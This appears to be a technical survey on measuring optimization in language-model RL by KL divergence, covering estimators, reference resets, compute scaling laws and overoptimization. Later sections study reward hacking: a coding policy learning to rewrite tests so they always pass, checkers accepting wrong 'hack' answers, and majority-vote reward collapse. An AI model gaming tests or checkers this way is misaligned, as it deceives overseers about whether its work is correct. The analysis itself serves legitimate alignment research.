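Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with λ = 0.001, using either k3 in the loss or the correct gradient. The two runs reached about the same accuracy at each sequence KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task in which the initial KL is large. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss barely reduced it. Also accounting for the effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster. They suspect the difference would also matter in long RL runs that move far from the reference policy, but they did not test this.

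Shah and colleagues compared the four versions in the table on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with coefficients from 0.05 to 1 and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Adding k3 to the reward caused collapse at every coefficient. Adding k1 to the loss made Llama unstable at all but one coefficient. In Qwen's stable runs, it performed about as well as no penalty, as the theory predicts.

To compare the two stable versions, they trained for 250 steps on the MATH dataset. At λ = 0.05, Qwen's scores with k1 in the reward were on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the corresponding gains were 16% and 4%. These are relative gains, not percentage points. The experiments used far fewer training steps and much shorter responses than a long reasoning run.

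Neither stable version of the penalty was clearly worth using in ordinary training. Scores generally fell as the coefficient rose, and in a separate experiment on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, Qwen3-4B did best with no penalty. In asynchronous training, however, the penalty helped. Shah and colleagues trained the same model for up to 350 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly the number of updates by which the sampler lags behind). Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Runs on MATH at a level of 10 showed the same pattern.

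None of the four versions has the correct gradient in asynchronous training, because the responses come from an older policy. The steadying effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on exactly the right penalty. Some pull towards a fixed model may be enough, although the experiments do not isolate the cause.

Given these results, inferring a run's KL from its configuration file is risky. A run with λ = 0.05 could have a working penalty, a penalty on a different quantity, or only added noise. The measured KL from the initial policy is much more useful than the coefficient for placing a run on the published axis.

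### Replacing the reference policy

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA found that in a long run with a fixed reference policy, the KL term could increasingly dominate the training objective, so that updates shrank. They addressed this with hard resets, which replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and clear the optimizer's stored state (such as running averages of past gradients). They did this several times over a sequence of eight runs.

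The paper describes two situations that led to resets. When the first run was extended, its validation scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, scores stopped improving while KL from the reference policy suddenly spiked. The paper gives the k3 formula for its penalty. If the logged KL used the same formula, part of such a spike could come from a few sampled tokens that training had made very unlikely, since k3 is sensitive to these.

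The second run used the same setup as the first after a reset, and validation scores kept improving. This is the clearest evidence that resets help, but the team reset the optimizer at the same time, and that alone might have been enough. In later stages, the team also added instruction-following problems, penalized responses that failed to stop, doubled the number of responses per prompt, and finally doubled the context window. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the later gains came from the reset.

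Huang and colleagues instead used the best checkpoint so far as the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140 and began to fall, although the reward on the training problems kept rising. They then resumed training from the step-140 checkpoint and penalized KL from it. Coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A coefficient of 1 prevented it but also stopped further improvement. Penalizing KL from the original base model made performance drop quickly.

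They call this pattern over-optimization, but the checker applied the same test to training and validation problems. By Lambert's distinction, a model that does better on its training problems and worse on new ones is overfitting. The published curves do not predict when overfitting will happen, because they describe a learned reward model that fails on unfamiliar responses.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL penalty. It penalizes the policy for adopting unlikely responses but does little to penalize it for abandoning good ones, so the policy can settle on a few shortcuts. As they raised λ, KL(π ‖ π_ref) fell sharply, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. This explanation doesn't fully fit their main experiments, which used k3 in the loss. As shown above, this loss uses each token's KL in the opposite direction, which does penalize abandoning old options, but only in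 contexts the current policy still reaches. It therefore cannot prevent the policy from losing solutions that it no longer starts.

Their alternative, ARMOR, has no penalty. It adds one correct response written by the reference policy to every group of training responses, and it replaces the policy's probabilities in the objective with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's. Another 200 steps with ARMOR raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37% to 43%. Qwen3-8B-Base had peaked at step 70, and another 220 steps with ARMOR raised its accuracy from 37% to 48%. The team selected every checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, which probably exaggerates the gains, but accuracy also rose on AIME 2025 and other tests. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps worked better than keeping it fixed.

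This method can distort a KL estimate in another way. Suppose one response in 16 comes from the reference policy, and KL is 10 nats in both directions. The average log-ratio is 10 on the policy's own responses but −10 on the reference's, so the batch average is 8.75 instead of 10. The software has to leave out the added responses when it estimates KL.

### What a reset does to the KL axis

After a reset, the logged KL starts again at zero, while the policy's distance from the initial policy stays the same. The logged KL then measures only the change since the last reset. In the ARMOR experiment, KL from the best checkpoint leaves out the first stage of training.

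Suppose a run has three resets, and the logged KL reaches 2 nats in each of its four legs. The legs add up in the same way as the KLs between consecutive policies. If log-ratios are normally distributed and c is the correlation between the changes in any two legs, the total is

8 + 24c nats.

Four legs of 2 nats each total 8 nats if the legs are unrelated and 32 if they all push in the same direction, because the square roots of their KL divergences then add. At c = −1/3, the legs cancel and the policy is back where it started. The illustrative gold reward is 1.11 at 8 nats and 1.43 at 32. With eight legs of 2 nats, the total is 16 nats if the legs are unrelated and 128 if they line up. The illustrative curve peaks between those totals, at 54.6 nats, so you can't tell from the log which side of the peak the run is on.

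The total KL can even exceed the figure for legs that line up, because real log-ratios are not always normally distributed. Suppose the initial policy gives a response a probability of one in a million. The first leg raises it to 1%, for a KL of 0.08 nats, and the second raises it to 90%, for a KL of 3.8 nats. Adding the square roots and squaring the sum gives 5.0 nats, but the true KL from the initial policy is 12.1. The first leg's KL was small because the policy still rarely produced the response. Once the second leg made the response common, the earlier ten-thousandfold increase counted in 90% of samples.

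There is an exact formula for two legs. Write π₁ for the policy at the reset and π₂ for the final policy. Then

KL(π₂ ‖ π₀) = KL(π₂ ‖ π₁) + average of [log π₁(y) − log π₀(y)], over responses sampled from π₂.

The last term resembles the KL logged at the end of the first leg, but it averages over responses from the final policy instead of π₁. In the A/B example, suppose the first leg raises A from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second raises it to 0.99. The logged values are 0.37 and 0.07 nats, which sum to 0.44. The last term is 0.57, so the true total is 0.64 nats.

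The old logs aren't enough to calculate that term, because it depends on responses generated after π₁ was replaced. The simplest solution is to keep the initial policy's weights and calculate k1 against them on new responses at each reset. A separate job can do this from saved checkpoints, so that training needs no extra memory.

### Repeated training with new reward models

Gao and colleagues did a calculation about repeated RLHF (RL from human feedback), in which developers train a policy for a while, collect new human comparisons, train a new reward model on them, and continue. The calculation assumes that the constants α and β stay the same in every round and that d, the square root of KL, adds up across rounds, as it would if every round moved the policy in the same direction. They based the second assumption on how KL grew during their own runs.

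If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) to the gold reward. Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Repeated training gains βd log k over a single round that covers the whole distance. The α term is unchanged, so under the paper's interpretation of the constants, new reward models reduce the damage from unfamiliar responses but not the loss from noise.

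With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.48, at a KL of 54.6 nats. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gold reward by 2.05, to 3.53. The peak would move to four times the distance, which is 16 times the KL, or 874 nats. A run at 400 nats would be far past the peak with one reward model but well before it with four.

The formula cannot hold for very large k, because it would let the gold reward grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. The unlimited growth comes from the RL law's infinite slope at the origin, since very short rounds stay in the region near the origin where the law is wrong. Gao and colleagues expected the law to break down below some minimum distance, but they did not measure that distance or test either assumption.

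The extra term comes from replacing the reward model, not the reference policy, although either change starts a new leg in the training log. The gold reward depends on the policy's responses, not on the model that KL is measured from. A run that keeps the same proxy after its reference is reset therefore continues along its old curve, with the same errors left to exploit.

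## How KL relates to training steps and compute

Developers who never logged KL from the initial policy usually know how many steps and GPU-hours a run took. Converting either number into KL requires a rule for how KL grows during training, and that rule depends on whether the updates keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

### KL and steps in the 2022 runs

In the RL runs behind *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, KL rose almost continuously during training. Without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly linearly. Under strong penalties, KL levelled off.

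When d grows by a fixed amount per step, the RL law has the same shape whether gold reward is plotted against steps or against d. If gold reward peaks at step 1,000, it would therefore return to its starting level at about step 2,700.

However, d grows at different rates per step in different runs. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same proxy, and the larger policy had the lower KL at the same number of steps. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL in both runs, so the larger policy must have peaked at a later step. This is decent evidence that KL is a better axis than steps for comparing policies of different sizes, although it comes from only two sizes.

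The paper doesn't explain why the larger policy moved more slowly. That policy started with a higher gold reward and had less to gain, which may have weakened the training signal. The same learning rate may also change a larger network's outputs by a different amount.

### Drift and random movement

Each update pushes the policy in a consistent direction, because the reward favours some responses over others. It also adds some random movement, because it is based on a limited sample of responses.

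If log-ratios are normally distributed, single updates add up in the same way as the legs between resets. When each of N updates has a KL of κ nats and the changes made by any two have correlation c, the KL from the initial policy is

Nκ + N(N − 1)cκ.

KL grows in proportion to the number of updates, N, when the updates are unrelated, and in proportion to N² when they all point in the same direction, as in the 2022 runs.

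Even a small correlation between updates is enough for drift to dominate a long run. With κ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, random movement and drift each contribute about 10 nats after 1,000 updates. After 10,000 updates, random movement contributes 100 nats and drift contributes 1,000. In a real run, the gradient's direction changes as the model learns, so updates far apart are probably less correlated than neighbouring ones, and KL should grow faster than linearly but slower than quadratically.

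The table extrapolates a run that has a KL of 10 nats at step 1,000. The last two columns add a working KL penalty to the drifting run, using the coefficients and the 0.3 correlation from the previous section's example. In these columns, d is assumed to grow more slowly as it nears the level where the penalty offsets any further gain in reward.

| Step | Random movement (nats) | Drift (nats) | Drift, λ = 0.01 (nats) | Drift, λ = 0.05 (nats) |
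|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 90 | 59 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 270 | 18 |

On the illustrative RL curve, the gold reward is a little past its peak at 100 nats, but at 1,000 nats it is −2.87, far below its starting level. A developer who knew only the KL at step 1,000 could not tell whether the KL at step 10,000 was 100 or 1,000 nats.

Two early measurements of KL can still leave its later value uncertain. Suppose the KL is 10 nats at step 1,000 and 28 nats at step 2,000. A power law through these points, with exponent 1.49, predicts 306 nats at step 10,000. A sum of a linear and a quadratic term also fits both points exactly, but predicts 460 nats. Measuring KL on a late checkpoint is much safer than extrapolating from early ones.

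### The surprisal ceiling

Quadratic growth can't continue forever. KL is an average log-ratio, so it splits into two averages over responses sampled from the trained policy:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of [−log π₀(y)] − average of [−log π(y)].

The surprisal of a response is its negative log-probability. KL is the average surprisal of the trained policy's responses under the initial policy, minus the trained policy's entropy. Entropy is never negative, so KL can't exceed this average surprisal. KL equals it when the trained policy always gives the same response to a prompt.

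In the A/B example, both responses have a surprisal of log 2, or 0.693 nats, so the KL cannot exceed 0.693 nats for any policy. Suppose training raises A's logit by 0.01 per step.

| Step | Probability of A | KL (nats) | Quadratic extrapolation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.125 |
| 200 | 0.881 | 0.328 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0.982 | 0.603 | 2 |
| 800 | 0.9997 | 0.690 | 8 |

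The logit drifts at a constant speed, but KL flattens because the policy has almost no probability left to move. In real training the drift would slow as well, because once every sampled response is the same, they all get the same reward and their GRPO advantages are zero.

The ceiling matters most for short responses. Suppose the trained policy's responses have an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token under the initial policy. For a 200-token answer, the ceiling is 60 nats, so the KL of the drifting run in the earlier table would have to stop growing quadratically before step 3,000. For a 5,000-token response, the ceiling is 1,500 nats. A KL of 1,000 nats is possible there only if the trained policy's entropy falls to 0.1 nats per token.

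The ceiling can also move during training. It rises when responses get longer or shift towards text that the initial policy would rarely write. The RLVR runs that Meng and colleagues studied mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked near the top, so surprisal per token probably rises only modestly in runs like those, though response length can change much more.

Some theory supports the expectation that outputs become fixed. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses a simplified model that chooses the next node on a path through a network, where several choices can be correct. Without a KL penalty, the gradient always pushes down the scores of incorrect nodes, which is pure drift. The correct nodes all earn the same reward, so once the policy stops choosing incorrect ones, the scores change only through random sampling. The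 paper proves that the policy's expected divergence from an even spread over the correct nodes never decreases. On average, this random movement therefore concentrates the policy on fewer of the correct answers.

A KL curve can be flat because the penalty is offsetting the reward, because training has stopped moving the policy, or because the outputs have become fixed. The policy's entropy helps distinguish the last case from the other two, because it is close to zero only then.

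When a policy's outputs become fixed, KL can also plateau at a very low value if the policy has settled on the kind of shortcuts that Huang and colleagues describe. A policy that keeps only the solutions that together made up 5% of its reference's outputs has a KL of about 3 nats. If it always wrote the same one of those solutions, its KL would be that solution's surprisal under the reference, which can still be small when the reference is a late checkpoint with low entropy.

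### Published KL curves

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 report KL values at known training steps. The clearest exception is a small experiment in *Closing the Loop* by Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026). They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter looped language model, which passes each token through the same block of layers several times. They applied RL to it in six short runs, with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, and logged KL from the reference policy.

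The table puts their runs next to the long NVIDIA run from the previous section.

| Run | Learning rate | Steps | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchenko and colleagues, trained on GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ | 140 | 0.013 on average over the first 20 steps, 0.084 over the last 20 |
| Marchenko and colleagues, trained on MATH | 10⁻⁵ | 140 | Below 0.001 at first, 0.003 at the end |
| Marchenko and colleagues, four other runs | 10⁻⁶ | 94 to 421 | About 0.0002 at the end |
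| *Scaling Up RL* | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Unclear | Plotted across eight runs, restarting after each reset |

The GSM8K run raised accuracy on those school mathematics problems from 35.3% to 47.3%. The MATH run changed accuracy from 55.7% to 55.2%, which is within the evaluation error. None of the runs at the lower learning rate changed the policy meaningfully. The team concludes that a KL that stays tiny is an early warning that a run will not produce a gain, and that it takes little compute to check. Their data fit this rule, but it needs more testing because only one of the six runs improved its score.

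The paper doesn't state whether its KL of 0.084 is a total per response or an average per token. The gain on GSM8K doesn't show which, because raising a pass rate from 35.3% to 47.3% requires only 0.03 nats in total. If 0.084 is a total, the policy has moved very little on the published axis. If it is an average per token and solutions run to 200 tokens, the total is about 17 nats.

KL in the GSM8K run grew more slowly than either a linear or a quadratic rule predicts. Between the first 20 steps and the last 20, average KL rose by a factor of 6.5, whereas linear growth would have given a factor of about 12 and quadratic growth about 119. Most of the learning came early, since accuracy had already reached 46.8% at step 100, so the drift may have weakened as the easy gains ran out. A run of 140 steps on a small looped model is weak evidence about long runs, but it does show that the quadratic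 rule from 2022 isn't universal.

Other papers plot KL but describe it only in words. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which compares a variant of GRPO with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, reports that the variant's KL from the reference was higher but stayed "quite stable" during training. It attributes the stability to a limit on how strongly bad responses push the policy. In *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* (2025), KL fluctuated once responses began to hit a 2,048-token limit, then settled while responses became shorter. That run had a KL constraint, so its plateau is weak evidence about unpenalized training.

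No frontier developer appears to have published a plot of KL from the initial policy against training steps for a long reasoning run, though one could exist in the appendix of a technical report. The figures people usually cite for such runs are compute budgets. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute.

Even the number of steps can be hard to establish. *Scaling Up RL* describes stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps" on about 16,000 GPU-hours. *ProRL*, a paper from the same team, appears to describe the same run, which took about 2,000 optimization steps according to a later study from Meta. The smaller figure fits the GPU-hours better, since 200,000 steps would leave about five GPU-minutes for each. The setup also makes four gradient updates per round of sampling, so a "step" could mean either a round or an update. If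 KL grows quadratically with steps, confusing the two changes the predicted KL by a factor of 16.

### What determines movement per step

The learning rate sets the scale of each update. Reasoning runs usually use the Adam optimizer or a variant of it, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. Each weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate at most per step, whether its gradients are large or small. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the movement, so a learning rate ten times smaller gives a KL about 100 times smaller at the same step, under both drift and random movement. Reaching the same KL then takes 10 times as many steps under drift and 100 times as many under random movement.

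The runs by Marchenko and colleagues roughly agree with this. Dividing the final KL of their two runs at 10⁻⁵ by 100 gives 0.0008 and 0.00003, and the runs at 10⁻⁶ ended with a KL of about 0.0002. The runs differed in starting checkpoint, task and length, so this only checks the order of magnitude.

PPO's clipping does little to limit KL over a long response. With a ratio limit of 1.2, each token's log-ratio can rise by 0.18 nats per round, so the log-ratio of a 1,000-token response can rise by 182 nats. Real updates are far smaller, so the learning rate and the training signal usually affect sequence KL more than the clipping range does.

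GRPO's training signal depends on how much the rewards vary within a group of responses to the same prompt. If all eight responses pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from them. Marchenko and colleagues use this to explain why the MATH run barely moved. About 77% of the model's attempts there were already correct, compared with about 30% in the GSM8K run.

The average solve rate alone can't explain a 28-fold difference in KL, though. If every prompt had the same pass rate, about 12% of groups would be uniform at a 77% solve rate and 6% at a 30% solve rate. The explanation works only if the MATH prompts varied widely in difficulty and the model nearly always solved most of them. The MATH run also started from a later checkpoint that had already trained on mathematics, which may matter as much as the solve rate.

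### Scaling laws with compute on the axis

Recent scaling laws for RL on reasoning tasks use compute instead of KL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such a law, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that a program can check. Their starting algorithm resembles GRPO without a KL penalty. The law is

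R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is compute, R is the pass rate on held-out problems and R₀ is its starting value. A is the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The pass rate was measured every 100 steps, with 16 responses to each of 1,000 problems held out from the training set. In the largest run on this model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the measurements up to 100,000. The fitted A was 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, but it levelled off near 65%. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave values of A within about 0.015 of each other, so the law predicts well as long as the recipe stays fixed.

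The coefficients A, B and C_mid are specific to one combination of model, data and algorithm, much as α and β in the KL laws are specific to one proxy. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Increasing the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised A. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the RL compute.

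For a fixed recipe, the law can be rewritten with KL on the axis if we know how KL grows. In the team's final recipe B was 2.01 when they compared recipes with a shared A. If compute is proportional to steps and the policy drifts, KL grows with C², and the fraction of the total gain becomes approximately

KL / (KL + K_mid),

where K_mid is the KL at C_mid. If the policy moves randomly, KL grows with C and the fraction is KL² / (KL² + K_mid²). Nobody has checked either form against measured KL.

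Reward growth early in the runs is weak evidence for drift. Khatri and colleagues excluded roughly the first 1,000 steps from their fits because reward rose almost linearly there. If d also grows linearly with steps, then reward grows linearly with √KL, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022 and as the argument about small changes predicts. Under random movement, reward would grow linearly with KL, which no theory in the earlier sections predicts.

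### Why equal compute doesn't mean equal KL

The compute for a step is roughly the number of responses times their average length times the compute per token, which grows with model size. None of these factors directly sets the size of the weight update. Doubling the response length roughly doubles the compute but leaves the learning rate unchanged. A larger batch also takes more compute, but its main effect on movement is to average out sampling noise, so drift makes up more of each update.

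Most runs by Khatri and colleagues took about 1,500 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps, or 1.5 GPU-hours per step. Their largest run used a larger batch and took 100,000 GPU-hours for 7,400 steps, or 13.5 per step. With 10,000 GPU-hours, the smaller-batch recipe could therefore run for about 6,700 steps and the larger-batch recipe for about 740. Suppose both had a KL of 10 nats at step 1,000. Under drift, where KL grows with the square of the number of steps, the smaller-batch run would end at 444 nats and the larger-batch run at 5.5. Under random movement, where KL grows in proportion to the number of steps, they would end at 67 and 7.4 nats.

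More compute doesn't guarantee a higher per-token KL from the starting model either, even over thousands of steps. The 100,000 GPU-hour run used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the rate in the small 140-step GSM8K run. If both optimizers behave like Adam and the two models respond similarly to changes in their weights, the larger run would have about 7 times the small run's per-token KL under drift, but only about an eighth of it under random movement. The models and tasks are too different to take either figure literally.

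Compute laws also leave out the gold reward. They fit the pass rate, which is the same kind of score that training maximizes, so the curve levels off instead of turning down. The closest substitute for a separate measure is performance on other benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues found that with small batches, these scores stagnated early while the pass rate on held-out training problems kept improving. Their scaling analysis includes no KL measurements from those runs, so converting its horizontal axis to KL would not show whether this gap opens at a particular KL.

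### What a run would have to log

To convert compute into KL, a developer has to record GPU-hours, the number of optimizer updates and the sequence KL from the original initial policy at the same checkpoints, including after any reset. The same log should include the learning rate, batch size and mean response length, which explain why the relation between compute and KL changes with the training recipe. It should also include entropy, which shows whether a KL plateau comes from fixed outputs.

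Measuring KL would add little compute to a study like the one by Khatri and colleagues. Their evaluations already generated 16,000 new responses every 100 steps, and estimating KL would only require computing the initial policy's probabilities for a sample of them. This takes much less compute than generating new text. One response to each of the 1,000 problems would be enough for a precise k1 estimate, if KL doesn't vary much between prompts.

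With about 75 such measurements, a developer could fit the exponent of KL against steps and see where it changes. Spikes like those in the NVIDIA run would depart from the fit. The fit would apply only to that recipe, so a developer who changed the learning rate or the response length would need new measurements before using compute to estimate KL again.

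## What equal KL hides, and other measures of optimization

Two runs with the same KL from the initial policy can have very different gold rewards, even if the KL is measured accurately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* raises this objection to its own use of KL on the horizontal axis when it compares RL with best-of-n.

### RL and best-of-n at the same KL

In the 2022 experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to push it past its peak. Gao and colleagues' intuition is that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n, while each RL step changes the policy that the previous step produced.

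At 5.9 nats, best-of-1,000 gains 3.24σ when rewards are normal. By the earlier small-change formula, an RL run with a correlation ρ of 0.3 needs 58 nats for the same gain. On a KL axis, the RL run appears to have had ten times as much optimization, although the reward has risen equally in both. (The made-up curves in the first section only illustrate the shape of each law, so comparing them would not show this difference.)

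Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is unsuitable for comparing different optimization algorithms. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, and some well-targeted changes alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. For example, if a model opens one response in 1,000 with a particular greeting and training makes the greeting universal, the KL is 6.9 nats, but a checker that reads only the final answer gives the same scores as before. If a model approves 90% of loan applications and training makes it reject 90% instead, the KL is only 1.8 nats.

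They defend the axis by arguing that KL gives clean trends as long as the optimization method stays fixed. Their evidence is the smooth trend in β and the matching peaks of the two policy sizes, described earlier. The small-change formula suggests why such trends appear. Runs with the same ρ get the same gain from the same KL, and runs that use one algorithm on one kind of reward probably have similar values of ρ. If a long reasoning run has a ρ of 0.15 and the published runs had 0.3, the long run needs four times as much KL for the same gain.

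### How little KL a rare exploit needs

Suppose one in 10,000 of a coding model's responses rewrites the tests so that they always pass, and training makes every response do this. By the log(1/p) formula, this needs a KL of only log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 0.0009 nats per token.

| Share of responses with the exploit | Sequence KL (nats) | KL per token over 10,000 tokens |
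|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (initial policy) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.000004 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.00006 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 0.0004 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 0.0008 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0.0009 |

These figures are close to the measurement noise. Ke and colleagues found a KL of 0.0004 to 0.0007 nats per token between two copies of the same model running on different software. If a run's KL is 400 nats with a standard error of 20, its developer could not tell from that number whether the policy had learned the exploit. Averaging over prompts makes the exploit's contribution even smaller. If the exploit works on only one prompt in 100, learning it completely adds 0.09 nats to the average.

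Whether a KL penalty discourages the exploit depends on how hard the problem is. If the initial policy solves a problem honestly 20% of the time, always solving it honestly takes 1.6 nats, far less than the exploit does. If it solves the problem honestly once in a million attempts, always solving it honestly takes 13.8 nats, more than the exploit does. The filtered policy would use the exploit in 0.05% of its responses on the easy problem and in 99% on the hard one.

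### Distance without direction

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what a KL penalty can guarantee when the checker makes mistakes. The paper assumes that the checker accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which it calls hacks, and that training is idealized and follows the exact gradient.

The training objective is the pass rate minus λ times the KL from the reference policy, and exact gradient ascent never lowers this objective. If training starts at the reference policy with pass rate p₀ and later reaches pass rate p, the KL is at most (p − p₀)/λ. With a starting pass rate of 20%, the KL can be at most 8 nats at λ = 0.1 and 800 nats at λ = 0.001.

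The share of responses that are hacks can then change by at most √(K/2), which is uninformative above 2 nats because it exceeds 1. This limit guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points only if the KL is at most 0.02 nats. The limit is loose for rare exploits, though. By the formula behind the table above, a policy that initially hacks in one of every 10,000 responses can raise that rate only to about 0.6% with 0.02 nats, and to about 28% with 2 nats.

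Neither limit concerns the direction of the change. The penalty depends on the current policy and the reference policy, but not on which of the accepted responses are right. Moya and colleagues prove a more general result by exchanging labels. Suppose the labels on correct accepted responses and hacks were swapped. The checker would give the same verdicts, so training would produce the same logs and the same policy at every step. But a method that reduced hacks under one labelling would reduce correct responses under the other. So no method that uses only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

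This is a worst-case result, so a KL penalty can still help on a particular task, especially if the reference policy rarely hacks and the KL stays small. The same argument applies to measurement, because any measure calculated only from the two policies and the checker's verdicts has the same value under both labellings.

The team also tested a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing a sequence of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model could pass by copying it. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of its responses to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct.

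In another version, audits checked whether accepted responses were really correct. The training method used the results to lower the probability of hacks without slowing the rise in the pass rate. It reached 97.2% correct when audits covered every accepted response and 95.2% when they covered about one in four.

If the initial model reproduced the mixture it was trained on, making every response correct requires a KL of at least log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, and making every response a hack requires the same minimum. A policy whose responses are almost all correct can therefore have the same KL from the initial model as one with almost no correct responses.

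The ideal policy under a KL penalty would have kept hacks and correct responses equally common, because responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. The shift to 98% hacks among accepted responses therefore came from how training moved the policy. Moya and colleagues trace such shifts partly to a feedback effect, in which hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. In simulations with a much simpler learner, correctness rose along with the pass rate when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and fell throughout when they made up 50%.

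In coding experiments at the UK AI Security Institute, models learned to exploit flawed tests both with and without a KL penalty.

### Changing only the answer

A per-token penalty can be small for some shortcuts. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) studies RLVR on problems without known answers. In the simplest version, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and the responses with the most common answer get the reward. A policy can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

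They argue that the penalty adds up over every token that changes. Changing a long chain of reasoning is therefore penalized at many tokens and changing the answer at only a few, though the reward depends only on the answer. Suppose that after its reasoning, the initial policy would answer "0" with probability 1%. Always answering "0" then adds 4.6 nats, while changing 3,000 reasoning tokens by 0.01 nats each adds 30.

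The argument compares the KL of the routes but does not prove which one training will take. It isn't specific to token-level penalties, because by the chain rule the exact sequence KL of the answer-only change is also 4.6 nats. And changing the reasoning may not require so much KL, since Meng and colleagues found that RLVR changes only a small share of positions.

The experiments support the argument more than this caveat suggests. Ye and colleagues used three models with up to 7 billion parameters, a λ of 0.005 and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. With majority voting, KL on the answer tokens rose sharply during training, while KL on the reasoning tokens grew much more slowly. Over ten epochs, the majority-voting policy collapsed to near-zero accuracy while its KL stayed low, so a developer who watched only KL would have missed the collapse. A policy rewarded for its own confidence also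 collapsed, but its KL spiked and its entropy vanished.

To prevent the collapse, the team stopped the reward from directly changing the answer tokens, so that it could only change the reasoning. Training then stayed stable. It was also stable when they let a quarter of the reward signal through to the answer tokens, but it degraded slowly at a half and collapsed quickly at three quarters. This is good evidence that the collapse came from the reward's direct effect on the answer tokens. The result may not apply to ordinary RLVR, where the checker knows the right answers and so does not reward a policy for repeating the same answer.

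### Proxy reward as the axis

Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimization, since RL and best-of-n both maximize it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. RL still needed a larger rise in proxy reward at first to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later peaked at a higher gold reward.

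The simple noise model explains why this axis might be less sensitive to the method. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, a proxy gain of g corresponds to an expected gold gain of

g × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. This holds for any method that selects responses only by their proxy score, whatever its KL.

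The 2022 runs with different KL penalties fall on one curve when gold reward is plotted against KL, but on different curves when it is plotted against proxy reward. This is because the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL and left the gold reward unchanged.

Comparing different reward models on this axis also requires a common scale for their scores.

The main weakness of proxy reward as a measure of optimization in long runs is that pass/fail rewards have a maximum. Once every response passes, the proxy reward cannot distinguish a policy at 1.6 nats from one at 400. The problem is worse in Moya and colleagues' digit task, where a policy could pass nearly 100% of the time with almost no correct responses.

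### Chi-squared divergence between visited states

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also uses distance from an initial policy, but measures it differently. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a proxy correlates with the true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, but optimizing it leaves the true reward below its starting level. Under the RL law, the true reward falls back to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at which it peaks, so a run can overoptimize for a long time before it counts as hacking by this definition.

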